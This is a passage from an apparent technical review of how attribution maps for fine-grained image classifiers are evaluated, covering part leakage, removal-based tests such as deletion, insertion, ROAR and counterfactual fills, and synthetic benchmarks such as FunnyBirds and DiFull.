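| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

SOP already processed its groups of features separately, which may explain why it lost little accuracy. The other models had never trained on fragments, so their large losses in the middle column don't measure leakage alone. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining. ProtoViT's regions cover only 16% of the image on average, so isolating them also removed much of the bird. Even with larger regions and retraining, ProtoViT reached only 44.8% accuracy.

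Tomczyk and colleagues also removed a part's pixels and measured how much of the part's evidence remained. In the part and prototype models other than SOP, between 62% and 108% remained, depending on the model and on what replaced the pixels. A "head" score that mostly remains after the head is removed is a poor explanation of what the head contributed.

Their own model, IsoPartFormer, divides the object into six parts and processes each one separately. It also processes every pair of parts together, so it can use relations between them, such as a particular head with a particular wing. The logit is exactly the sum of the part and pair terms. To get one number per part, the team adds half of each pair term to the term for each part in the pair.

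These claimed contributions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measured effects of removing the parts, compared with at most 0.34 for the competing models. The 0.94 comes from deleting a part's patches from the model's input, which suits this design especially well, but replacing the pixels with the mean colour still gave 0.90. The most convincing comparison is with a version that scored only 0.31, because it had the same parts and training losses but unrestricted attention, so little differed except the leakage.

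Isolating the parts lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on birds, aircraft and cars. On CUB, the larger version's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.9%. Counting the steps that find the object and its parts, it requires about 3.5 times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the same network.

The guarantee against leakage holds only while the division into parts stays fixed, because the step that finds the parts uses the whole photograph. When the team repeated that step after removing a part, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Replacing the background with one from another photograph had no effect when the parts stayed fixed, but changed 21.5% of the predictions when the parts were found again. Like CALM, IsoPartFormer can explain only a newly trained classifier.

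### Which maps leakage affects

Leakage directly undermines CAM, Grad-CAM and other maps that score cells of a deep grid. Contrastive versions such as Finer-CAM and SCOUT have the same problem, as does CALM, whose probabilities describe where the evidence is in the grid. Kim and colleagues' proof that CALM's scores add up to the prediction still holds, but it applies to cells rather than parts of the bird. The risk is probably greatest with transformers, where the evidence for mixing is most direct. The evidence for convolutional networks is less direct and varies between models, as the ProtoTree and ProtoPNet results show.

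Region swapping is also vulnerable to information leaking between parts. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of a bird with the same part of another species before the network processed it. With unrestricted attention, the score for the new part still favoured the original species in 86.3% of cases, against 3.1% with isolation. Goyal and colleagues insert cells after the network has mixed information from different parts, so those cells may also carry leaked information.

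Methods that hide pixels avoid this error because they measure a region's effect wherever the network stores the evidence from that region. In the mixed version of the toy classifier, occluding the head and the wing gives the correct scores of 3 and 1. Integrated gradients also gives 3 and 1 if the baseline contributes nothing. FG-VCE doesn't avoid the error, because it suppresses grid cells instead of pixels.

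Pixel-level maps can still be hard to interpret when features mix. If hiding the head lowers the score by 3, some of that drop may come from changes in the wing's features. The map correctly shows that the head's pixels mattered, but not whether the classifier used the head alone or together with the wing. Guided Grad-CAM can darken even the pixels that mattered, because it multiplies a pixel-level map by a Grad-CAM map, and leakage may have moved those pixels' evidence to another cell.

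## Whether removing pixels measures what a model uses

Researchers also remove pixels to evaluate maps produced by any method. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, removing the highest-ranked ones should damage the prediction faster than removing any others. Such tests need no part labels, so they work on Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft as well as on CUB. They also measure the classifier's own response. If a network uses the sea to recognise gulls, a map that highlights the sea should do well, because removing the sea ruins the prediction.

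### Deletion, insertion and remove-and-classify

Petsiuk and colleagues score an attribution map by removing pixels from an image (deletion) or restoring them (insertion), starting with the highest-ranked. Each score is the area under the curve of the class score against the share of the image removed or restored. A better map has a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score. Insertion can start from an empty image or a heavily blurred one.

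In the toy classifier with four regions, suppose a map scores the head 3, the breast 2, the wing 1 and the background 0. Removing the regions from highest score to lowest reduces A's logit from 6 to 3, 1, 0 and 0. Dividing by the original logit gives 1, 0.5, 0.17, 0 and 0, and the area under this curve is 0.29. The opposite order gives 1, 1, 0.83, 0.5 and 0, with an area of 0.71. The average area over all possible orders is 0.5.

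A removal curve's score depends only on how the map ranks the parts. A map of 100, 2, 1, 0 also scores 0.29, although it implies that the head matters 50 times as much as the breast. Removal curves therefore can't show whether a map satisfies completeness or gets the size of any contribution right.

In this toy classifier the insertion score is always 1 minus the deletion score, so it adds nothing. The two scores come apart when regions interact. Take a map that ranks the head first and the wing last, and two classifiers with a score of either 0 or 1:

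| The score is 1 if | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| the head or the wing is visible | 0.875 (worst possible) | 0.875 (best possible) |
| the head and the wing are both visible | 0.125 (best possible) | 0.125 (worst possible) |

With the first classifier, restoring the head alone recovers the score, but during deletion the wing keeps the score high until the last step. A map can therefore do very well on one test and very badly on the other even when both measurements are correct.

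The deletion score also depends on which output we track. If we track A's probability in the toy classifier instead of its logit, removing the head lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.5, and later removals don't change it. Every order that starts with the head therefore gets the same deletion score, no matter when the breast is removed.

Remove-and-classify counts correct predictions over a whole dataset instead of following one class score. Kim and colleagues blur the top k% of the pixels in every photograph and compute

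R(k) = accuracy after blurring the top k% / accuracy after blurring a random k%.

A lower ratio is better. On CUB, the EM version of CALM brought this ratio close to zero when between 10% and 50% of the pixels were blurred, and its lead on ImageNet was smaller. The random baseline is easy to beat, though, because blurring scattered pixels leaves sharp ones between them that still show the bird, while blurring a solid patch of the same total area can hide the whole head. Any compact map that lands on the bird should therefore do much better than random, even if it highlights the wrong part.

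### Four families compared on birds and dogs

The broadest published comparison on fine-grained data is the one for FG-VCE. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests for 13 methods on 500 images, swapping 1.8% of the pixels at a time between the original and a heavily blurred copy. With ResNet-50, they report these areas, in percent:

| Family | Method | CUB, insertion | CUB, deletion | Dogs, insertion | Dogs, deletion |
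|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Guided backpropagation | 39.71 | 14.72 | 37.02 | 12.10 |
| Propagation | Integrated gradients | 35.38 | 13.56 | 33.67 | 12.71 |
| Perturbation | RISE | 35.49 | 17.27 | 32.61 | 15.11 |
| Perturbation | Extremal perturbations | 32.16 | 14.87 | 30.03 | 12.55 |
| Activation | Grad-CAM | 36.43 | 18.61 | 35.13 | 16.32 |
| Activation | Grad-CAM++ | 36.58 | 18.51 | 36.24 | 17.51 |
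| Activation | Score-CAM | 37.09 | 18.56 | 37.43 | 17.22 |
| Activation | FG-CAM | 41.31 | 14.55 | 39.62 | 13.07 |
| Activation | CALM | 34.18 | 14.23 | 32.93 | 13.27 |
| Contrastive | Contrastive Grad-CAM | 37.18 | 17.92 | 36.12 | 16.84 |
| Contrastive | SCOUT | 33.78 | 13.01 | 32.19 | 11.24 |
| Contrastive | CCE | 40.47 | 11.14 | 39.57 | 12.54 |
| Contrastive | FG-VCE | 43.02 | 10.27 | 42.15 | 12.08 |

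FG-VCE leads in three of the four columns, and SCOUT has the lowest deletion score on the dogs. With VGG-16, FG-CAM has a higher insertion score on CUB than FG-VCE (39.26 against 34.25), and guided backpropagation has the lowest deletion score on the dogs. Guided backpropagation also beats Grad-CAM on both scores in every column above, even though scrambling the network's weights hardly changes the maps it produces.

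The paper gives two deletion scores for FG-VCE on CUB in the same setting, 10.27 in the main comparison and 9.27 in a later one. The version without Gaussian suppression scored 10.14, so suppression improved deletion only if 9.27 is correct. The paper also labels the second network VGG-16 in some places and VGG-19 in others, with the same results.

The figures for the older methods are more puzzling. Wang and colleagues earlier ran the same kind of test for CCE, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and in steps of 3.6%. For eight methods, the ResNet-50 insertion score on CUB is exactly 20.00 lower than that ImageNet score, and for six of the eight, the deletion scores on the two datasets are identical. RISE, for example, has an insertion score of 55.49 on ImageNet and 35.49 on CUB, and a deletion score of 17.27 on both. Separate experiments on different photographs are very unlikely to produce this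 pattern. Zhang and colleagues don't explain it, and it may come from a mistake in preparing the table. Guided backpropagation ranks high because its insertion score is only 10.00 lower than on ImageNet, and it would have come last if the gap had been 20.00.

CCE's rank also changes, from slightly worse than RISE on the ImageNet deletion test (17.96 against 17.27) to better on CUB (11.14), where RISE's score is still 17.27. Until someone explains these figures, the table is poor evidence about which family works best on birds.

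Zhang and colleagues also propose a third measure, the compact activation score:

ξ = C × (number of cells in the feature map) / (number of non-zero cells in the dominant map).

C is the sum of the dominant map divided by a normalised sum of the features after the replacements. The dominant map is FG-VCE's own map of what supports the correct class. RISE and guided backpropagation don't produce one, and the paper doesn't say how it computed their scores. FG-VCE scores highest on CUB with 9.53, compared with 7.85 for CCE and 7.21 for FG-CAM. The formula favours small maps by design, because halving the number of non-zero cells doubles the score if C stays the same. It doesn't require the classifier's output to change when those cells are removed.

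### The same birds under another protocol

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, recomputed the maps of many of these methods and tested them all on the same photographs, with the same target classes, steps and constant fill. They used 3,000 images per network. Some of their results on CUB, on a scale from 0 to 1, are:

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion |
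|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-VCE, single-class map | 0.738 | 0.094 | 0.615 | 0.106 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.728 | 0.079 | 0.612 | 0.098 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.727 | 0.095 | 0.595 | 0.098 |
| Score-CAM | 0.716 | 0.082 | 0.611 | 0.094 |
| RISE | 0.697 | 0.082 | 0.583 | 0.085 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.638 | 0.047 | 0.514 | 0.060 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.118 | 0.050 |

In Zhang and McMillan's tests, FG-VCE no longer has a large lead over Grad-CAM. It does slightly better on insertion and worse on deletion. The comparison isn't quite fair to FG-VCE, because they tested only its first step, the occlusion map for the predicted class, and left out the two maps it makes for a misclassified bird.

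Integrated gradients has the best deletion score on VGG-16 and the worst insertion score. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ImageNet and suggested that propagation methods scatter their scores, which helps them to locate isolated pixels that matter. But the good deletion score may instead come from the network reacting to the speckle that covering scattered pixels leaves all over the bird. Restoring scattered pixels to an empty picture doesn't bring back a recognisable head or wing, which could explain the poor insertion score. A random ranking is just as scattered, so its scores would help to separate the two explanations, but neither table includes one.

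### Removal tests with a rival class

Ordinary deletion follows one class, so it doesn't suit a contrastive map. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference on CUB: Grad-CAM and its Finer-CAM version both had a deletion score of 0.024. They argue that the whole curve is meaningless for a map of small details, since most of the curve records what happens as the rest of the bird disappears. They therefore remove only the top 5% or 10% of the pixels and measure the relative confidence drop,

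RD = (fall in the probability of P) − (fall in the probability of Q),

where Q is the most similar class. In the toy classifier, removing the head lowers A's probability by 0.38 and raises B's by 0.38, so RD is 0.76. Removing the breast gives 0. On CUB, the Finer-CAM version raised RD from 0.101 to 0.112 at 5% and from 0.113 to 0.121 at 10%. These are small gains, although the classifier named only 58.4% of the CUB birds correctly and may not have had much confidence to lose.

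The measure also gives higher scores to maps made with the same rival class as the test. On Birds-525, which covers 525 bird species, Finer-CAM's RD at 5% was 0.198 with the second-ranked class as the rival and 0.174 with the fourth. The lower score was no better than plain Grad-CAM's. The paper acknowledges that using the second-ranked class optimises the measure directly. That is reasonable if the question is about that rival, but it means the test is not very independent of the method.

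Replacing pixels can add evidence as well as hide it. When a black square over a red-winged blackbird's shoulder makes the bird look like a plainer species, RD measures both effects together.

Wang and colleagues proposed the Class Deviation Score for CCE:

CDS = (fall in P's logit) / (1 + average divergence between the other classes' outputs before and after).

The score is high when the altered photograph loses P and the other classes are unaffected. However, it measures the altered photograph rather than the map. CCE searches for such a photograph, so its score of 5.96 on ImageNet with ResNet-50, against 4.43 for extremal perturbations, mainly confirms that the search worked. Elisha and colleagues add that the score does not take any particular rival class into account. They also criticise an older measure, CAUC, for multiplying the class probabilities, because a rival that starts with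 a low probability can then distort the result.

Elisha and colleagues offer four replacements, each an area under a curve as black covers from 10% to 90% of the picture:

- **CCS** (one class against another) takes a map of "why Q rather than P?" and measures P's lead over Q as the highlighted pixels disappear.
- **CGC** (one class against its relatives) averages the fall in P's probability and the mean rise in the probabilities of the other classes in its group.
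- **PGS** (a whole group) measures the mean fall in the probabilities of all the group's classes.
- **CGS** (one group against another) averages the mean fall in the first group and the mean rise in the second.

CGC comes closest to the birdwatcher's question of what sets a species apart from similar ones. CCS is less convincing because a map can do well in the early steps without finding anything that supports Q. Removing the evidence for Q should leave P further ahead, but removing empty sky also leaves P ahead.

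The team tested the scores on everyday photographs, not a bird dataset. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) came first on all four. It also had the best ordinary deletion scores, but came only third on CDROP, an older contrastive measure that adjusts for how much of the picture a map highlights. Elisha and colleagues take this as a fault in CDROP, because IIA's maps look focused. Choosing between measures by which one favours the expected winner is circular. Three of the four researchers had also helped to develop IIA. In Zhang and McMillan's tests on CUB, which used ordinary insertion and deletion, IIA never beat Grad-CAM.

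### Pictures unlike any the network has trained on

A photograph with half its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training set. When the class probability falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the network's poor performance on unfamiliar images.

ROAR (remove and retrain) removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The new network has seen missing pixels during training, so their unfamiliarity can't explain a drop in accuracy. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several attribution methods did little better than random rankings in this test.

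But the network retrained for ROAR doesn't have to use the same evidence as the original classifier. Suppose the original classifier relied on heads and a map correctly highlights them. With the heads removed from every picture, the new network can learn to use the wings, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct map gets a bad score. ROAR measures how much information about the species is left in the picture, rather than what the original classifier used. It also requires retraining for every attribution method and every proportion of pixels removed.

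ROAD (remove and debias) keeps the original network and makes the altered images less strange by estimating the removed pixels from their neighbors and adding a little noise. This avoids hard black edges. But the feathers around a red-winged blackbird's shoulder patch are black, so ROAD would replace the patch with plain black, which is again evidence for another species.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much the fill can matter when testing maps of a transformer that classifies breast scans. With a black fill, a random ranking had a deletion score of 0.355 and the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test barely distinguished them from chance. When the experimenters instead blocked the transformer's attention to the removed patches, the difference was much clearer, with the random ranking scoring 0.512 and the methods between 0.336 and 0.447. The black fill was far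 darker than anything in the scans, so this experiment exaggerates the problem for ordinary photographs.

The paper also concludes that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the fill, but its evidence that the top method changes is weaker. Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.346 to Grad-CAM's 0.347 with black fill, where lower is better, and 0.327 to Grad-CAM's 0.323 when the fill was each scan's lowest intensity. Both gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Elisha and colleagues found the same trends with blur and noise as with black.

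Even where the order holds, scores from different papers can't be compared directly. On the same 500 ImageNet photographs, one of Zhang and McMillan's methods had an insertion score of 0.487 with a constant fill and 0.628 with blur. A blurred picture already contains the colours and the rough outline, so the curve starts higher.

Step size also affects the score. If we remove two regions at a time in the toy classifier, the curve is 1, 0.17, 0 and the area rises from 0.29 to 0.33. A map that wrongly ranks the breast above the head then gets the same score as the correct one. On a 224-pixel photograph, each 1.8% step in the FG-VCE comparison is slightly smaller than a cell of a 7 by 7 grid, so that test can at least separate neighbouring cells.

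### Rankings that never consult the classifier

A removal score means little without the score of a ranking that knows nothing about the model. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, provide several such controls on CUB. Their classifier cuts each photograph into segments, computes features for each one and adds up the evidence. Its explanation ranks the segments by their contribution to the predicted class. To delete a segment, the team sets its features to zero and runs the rest of the model again, so there is no need to choose a fill colour. On 3,000 test images, the results were:

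| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion | Same prediction with only the top segment | Prediction changed without the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own ranking | 0.444 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| Segment area, largest first | 0.475 | 0.657 | 84.8% | 18.3% |
| Random, matched for area | 0.497 | 0.647 | 83.3% | 15.7% |
| Random | 0.555 | 0.620 | 68.2% | 6.9% |

The model's own ranking is the best in every column. But ranking the segments by size, which requires no access to the classifier, achieves about three quarters of the same improvement over the random ranking in each column.

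This means that most of a good removal score can come from finding the bird, just as most of a good keypoint score can. The area ranking may still be right, since the largest segment often contains much of the bird and the model probably depends on it. Choosing between the head and the wing may account for little of the score, and differences of one or two points between methods are hard to interpret without such controls.

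In another control, Eisenberg and colleagues ranked segments by attention alone instead of the model's full importance score, which combines attention (how much weight each segment gets) with the class evidence in that segment. The removal curves were almost the same. They conclude that the removal test measures whether the explanation picks the right regions, and they use a separate test for whether the named features in those regions make sense.

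### Reaching the right output by another route

Zhang and McMillan argue that partly restoring a picture may bring the class probability back through different features from those that produced the original prediction. They call this pathway rerouting. The curve records only the output, so it can't show this change, even with better fills and controls.

To show that this can happen, they wrote EQO, a search that optimises the insertion curve directly for each photograph. It looks for five nested masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture, and maximises the logit for each. The map is the average of the masks. On CUB with ResNet-50, EQO's insertion score was 0.772, while no existing method scored above 0.615. Yet its maps were scattered fragments, and its deletion score of 0.112 was the worst in the comparison.

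Two further tests looked behind the score. In the first, the researchers took the untouched photograph and switched off the last feature maps one by one, each time choosing the one whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the class probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those feature maps still off and computed

ρ = insertion score with the feature maps off / ordinary insertion score.

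An attribution map whose score depends on the original features should lose much of that score when those features are switched off, so a high ρ suggests that the score depends on other features. On 500 CUB photographs with VGG-16, ρ was 0.74 for EQO, 0.48 for Grad-CAM, 0.44 for RISE and 0.54 for FG-VCE. In a control on ImageNet, switching off the same number of randomly chosen feature maps left the scores almost unchanged.

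The second test used EQO to explain each of 999 ImageNet classes in an entirely black picture. The picture contained no evidence for any class, yet EQO made VGG-16 predict the target class 95% of the time. By leaving some pixels black and replacing others with the fill colour, the search could draw a pattern that the network responded to.

The same paper proposes a fix called ClipGrad, which cancels any step of the search that would push a feature further from its value in the original photograph. With the strictest version, the black picture produced the requested class only 0.1% of the time. That version's insertion score on CUB with VGG-16 was 0.724, about the same as Grad-CAM's. A looser version scored 0.753, higher than any existing method in the comparison.

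It is less clear how far this undermines ordinary removal tests. Grad-CAM and RISE lost more than half of their insertion scores when the important feature maps were turned off, so their scores depended largely on the original features. The same was true of extremal perturbations, a method that also searches for a mask but requires it to be smooth. The danger is greatest for methods that optimise these curves, such as the subset search of Chen and colleagues and the trained explainer of Schinagl and colleagues, neither of which Zhang and McMillan tested.

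They acknowledge that their diagnosis also has limits. Hiding any part of a picture changes the features somewhat, and no value of ρ marks the point at which a map becomes unfaithful. Switching off feature maps can also put the network in unnatural states. On a transformer, where they hid patches instead, EQO's ratio of 0.45 was no worse than those of two established methods, although the black picture still revealed EQO's flaw.

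### Filling the gap from a counterfactual image

Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, replace pixels with what an image of the rival class would have in the same place. Their test has five steps:

1. Train a generator that turns pictures of class P into pictures of class Q and back.
2. Convert a real picture of P into a counterfactual, and keep the pair only if the classifier gives Q a probability of at least 0.8.
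3. Compute an attribution map and select its highest-ranked pixels.
4. Copy those pixels from the real picture into the counterfactual, smoothing the edges, and run the classifier on this hybrid.
5. Repeat with more and more pixels, and plot the rise in P's probability against the share of the picture copied.

The area under this curve is the DAC score, and higher is better. In effect, DAC is an insertion test that starts from a picture of Q instead of an empty one. The hybrid should look far more natural than a picture with holes, because the generator tends to preserve the pose, lighting and background. The test is also contrastive, since copying a feature that P and Q share changes nothing. Unlike the region swapping of Goyal and colleagues, it works on pixels, so the classifier processes the whole hybrid from the first layer.

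The team also adapted existing methods to use the pair. Integrated gradients, for instance, can use the counterfactual as its baseline instead of a black image. The most demanding test used electron-microscope images of synapses in the fruit fly brain. A network can classify these synapses by the chemical messenger they release, but human experts can't see the difference.

| Map | Handwritten digits | Synapses |
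|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual as baseline | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Difference between the two pictures | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Random | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Ordinary Grad-CAM did worse than random on the synapses. The adapted methods beat the ordinary versions throughout, but they had the advantage of access to the picture that the test starts from. Marking the pixels that differ between the two pictures, without using the classifier, matched the best method on the digits. It fell well behind on the synapses, where the best adapted method, based on DeepLIFT, scored 0.79. That gap suggests that the maps picked out the differences that the classifier used, rather than every difference that the generator had made.

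This test would be hard to run on the whole of CUB because it needs a generator for each of the 19,900 pairs among the 200 species, and CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species. Eckstein and colleagues also discard every picture that the generator fails to convert, so the score covers only the easier cases. And a generator may learn to change only some of the features that separate two species, so a map would get no credit for finding the others.

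### A fairer removal test for birds

A useful study could start with 20 of the 19,900 species pairs, chosen because a classifier often confuses them, provided that someone collected more photographs of those species to train the generators. Researchers could then run each attribution method on one fixed classifier and track the difference between the two species' logits. They could repeat the removal test, replacing the removed pixels with black, blur, ROAD's estimates and content from the counterfactual in turn. Every table should include a random ranking, a ranking matched for area and a ranking that marks the whole bird evenly.

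If the methods kept the same order under all four fills, and the best ones clearly outperformed the outline of the bird, the blur tests, which take less compute, would be good enough for choosing a method. If the order changed, the result with counterfactual content should count for more, because it comes closest to measuring how the classifier would respond to a real bird of the other species. Methods that optimise a removal curve should be tested with a fill that they did not train on, along with a check such as ρ or the black picture.

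## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Part annotations don't record what a classifier used, and removing pixels can produce images unlike any it was trained on. Researchers can reduce both problems by building their own images or network. They have rendered birds with removable parts, cut a network's connections so that some regions can't affect a class score, and added artificial marks to ordinary photographs.

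*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model's output, either of which could be called the right answer. The designer of the images knows which features determine the label, but a map's faithfulness depends on which ones influence the output. The two can differ because a model can solve an artificial task in a way that the designer didn't expect.

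### FunnyBirds

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is the most relevant artificial dataset for bird recognition. It contains 50,500 rendered pictures of 50 invented species, with 500 of the pictures set aside for testing. Every bird has the same body, with one of 4 beaks, 3 eye types, 4 kinds of feet, 6 wing types and 9 tails. The 50 species are a random sample of the 2,592 possible combinations. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects also vary at random. A human expert named 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

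Because each picture comes from a 3D scene, the program can render it again without the beak and show what was behind it, instead of covering the beak with a black square or blur. The team also removed up to five parts from the birds in half of the training images, so the classifier has been trained on birds with missing parts. If a bird without a tail could belong to several species, the training target gives each of them equal probability.

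The measured importance of part k is the resulting fall in the logit S of the correct species:

gₖ = S(x) − S(x without part k).

To get a map's own score for a part, the team adds up its pixel values there. Three main scores, each from 0 to 1, then describe the map:

- **Correctness** is ½ + ½ × the average rank correlation between the map's part scores and the measured ones. A random ranking gets 0.5.
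- **Completeness** concerns the parts that the map marks as important. It rewards maps whose marked parts are enough to identify the species and whose removal changes the prediction, and penalises marking parts or background objects that hardly affect the logit.
- **Contrastivity** uses two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird. The map for each species should give more weight to that species' own pair. Guessing gets 0.5.

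Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The main results, in the order completeness, correctness, contrastivity, are:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.95, 0.67, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.59, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.65, 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.97, 0.69, 0.84 | 0.87, 0.53, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63, 0.74 |
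| Gradient times input | 0.84, 0.55, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.54, 0.80 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91, 0.75, 0.93 | 0.74, 0.55, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.70, 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.79, 0.73, 0.83 | 0.70, 0.56, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.75 |
| Transformer Attribution | – | – | 0.90, 0.74, 0.95 |

BagNet, with its 33-pixel receptive field and built-in map, had the highest average of the three scores, 0.90. Transformer Attribution and Grad-CAM on VGG-16 followed with 0.86. The prototype model ProtoPNet averaged 0.48. LIME averaged about 0.30 only because its yes-or-no maps don't rank the parts, which gave it zeros for correctness and contrastivity.

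Of the methods the team ran on all three networks, integrated gradients had the highest overall average, at 0.83, against 0.74 for Grad-CAM and 0.72 for RISE. On correctness alone the order reverses, with RISE averaging 0.69, Grad-CAM 0.67 and integrated gradients 0.64. Integrated gradients leads overall because of the other two scores. Contrastivity is arguably the most useful score for telling species apart. The team computed it only on pictures where removing the parts confirmed that each pair mattered more to its own species. Grad-CAM's contrastivity on the transformer was 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

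Correctness was low everywhere. The best of these methods on ResNet-50 scored 0.59, equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.18. Hesse and colleagues conclude either that the methods find important areas fairly well but can't reliably rank them, or that a map is too simple to describe the network.

The way Hesse and colleagues measure importance may also contribute. Their measure is occlusion with a perfect fill, so like other forms of occlusion it has trouble with parts that can substitute for each other. Since the 50 species are a random draw from 2,592 combinations, a bird without its tail still fits only one species about 86% of the time, and a bird without its eyes about 96%. A well-trained classifier should therefore stay confident when almost any single part is removed. Its logit may still fall, but the task hardly determines which part should cause the largest fall. They acknowledge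 that their measure assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately.

A part's measured effect also depends on how it is removed. *DECAF* (You, 2026) reproduced the published RISE correctness scores to within 0.005, then filled the gap with inpainting or background texture instead. The sizes of the parts' effects under the original removal had an average rank correlation of only 0.32 with those under these two fills. The classifiers had not been trained on such fills, which is a reason to prefer the original removal, but the low correlation also shows how much the "known" ranking depends on which removals the classifiers were trained on.

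One FunnyBirds experiment tested the region-swapping method of Goyal and colleagues on pairs of birds in the same pose that differed in a single part, so the correct answer was known. With VGG-16, the search made an average of 1.65 swaps between locations with no part in common, and 2.75 when about four parts differed. Leakage could account for some of these swaps, but a user who looked only at the highlighted regions would still be misled about which part differed.

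### Mosaics and disconnected cells

An easier way to create a test with a known answer is to combine several photographs in a grid. The grid pointing game puts four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 mosaic and computes a map for one of the four classes. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in that class's tile, so a uniform map gets 0.25. A similar test, Focus!, also uses mosaics.

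Both tests assume that the evidence for a class lies only in its own tile. To make this more likely, researchers choose photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. But even a confidently classified tile can raise the logit of a class that it doesn't show. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) gives an example with two breeds of dog, where the second dog's features raise the first breed's logit. A map that highlights both dogs then loses points even though it is faithful. The assumption would be even less likely to hold for a mosaic of four sparrows, since all four tiles contain most of the features that raise any one sparrow's logit.

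In their DiFull test, Rao and colleagues alter the network so that each tile in a two-by-two grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification step. The other three tiles can't affect that tile's score, so any positive attribution in those tiles must be a mistake. To make the test harder, they put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right tiles. A milder version, DiPart, separates only the final steps, so a little information can still cross the borders between tiles.

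On VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input were nearly perfect on DiFull, because the output's gradient with respect to disconnected tiles is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected tile doesn't change the output. RISE often assigned attribution to disconnected tiles, as it does to the useless background in the toy classifier.

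Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class, although only one of them could affect the score. Suppose each tile corresponds to one cell of a feature map for pointed ears, and the map has the value 4 in the top-left and bottom-right tiles, which both show dogs. The gradient of the top-left score is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 in the others. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to 0.25 and multiplies every cell by that weight, so both dogs get 1. LayerCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, so the top-left dog gets 4 and the bottom-right dog gets 0.

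This failure is weaker evidence about ordinary bird classifiers than it seems. Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing at the last layer of an unaltered ResNet, but the altered network creates differences that the averaging removes. As Rao and colleagues suggest, the result matters for models that have learned to rely on one fixed area of the image.

A good DiFull score is weak evidence for a method. Guided backpropagation passes the test, yet its map of a bird barely changes when the network's weights are randomised. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient. They also show that someone could rewrite a network, without changing its outputs, so that layer-wise relevance propagation credits pixels that have no influence on them. DiFull also can't assess where attribution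 falls within a tile, so it can't show whether a method highlights a bird's head or its wing.

Applying all the methods at the same depth gave the most useful comparison between families of methods. People usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and integrated gradients at the pixels, so Grad-CAM has much less of the network to explain. On ordinary mosaics, integrated gradients did poorly at the pixels, with positive values almost as likely outside the right tile as inside it. At the last layer, it did about as well as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did badly when applied at early layers. The 2023 paper found the same trends in seven networks.

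Smoothing had a similar effect. After a heavy blur, the pixel-level maps of integrated gradients on VGG-11 outperformed Grad-CAM's last-layer maps, so much of the apparent gap between the two families comes from depth and noise. However, the blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels in a 448-pixel mosaic, which would merge a bird's bill with its eye.

### Marks planted in photographs

Some tests plant a feature in real photographs and control its role. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) trains networks to respond to a trigger pattern and uses the trigger as the right answer. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) adds a copyright tag to faces at a known position to test counterfactual methods. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded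 *Where's Waldo?* scenes. Highlighting the scenery is an error because the scenery doesn't predict the shape. But a network may need only one corner to recognise a square, so the full outline isn't quite the right answer.

The most informative recent experiment varies whether a watermark helps a network distinguish the classes. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

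The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 when the watermark appeared more often on dogs and 0.79 when it appeared equally often on both. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 in both cases. A good attribution method should therefore give the watermark much more weight in the first group.

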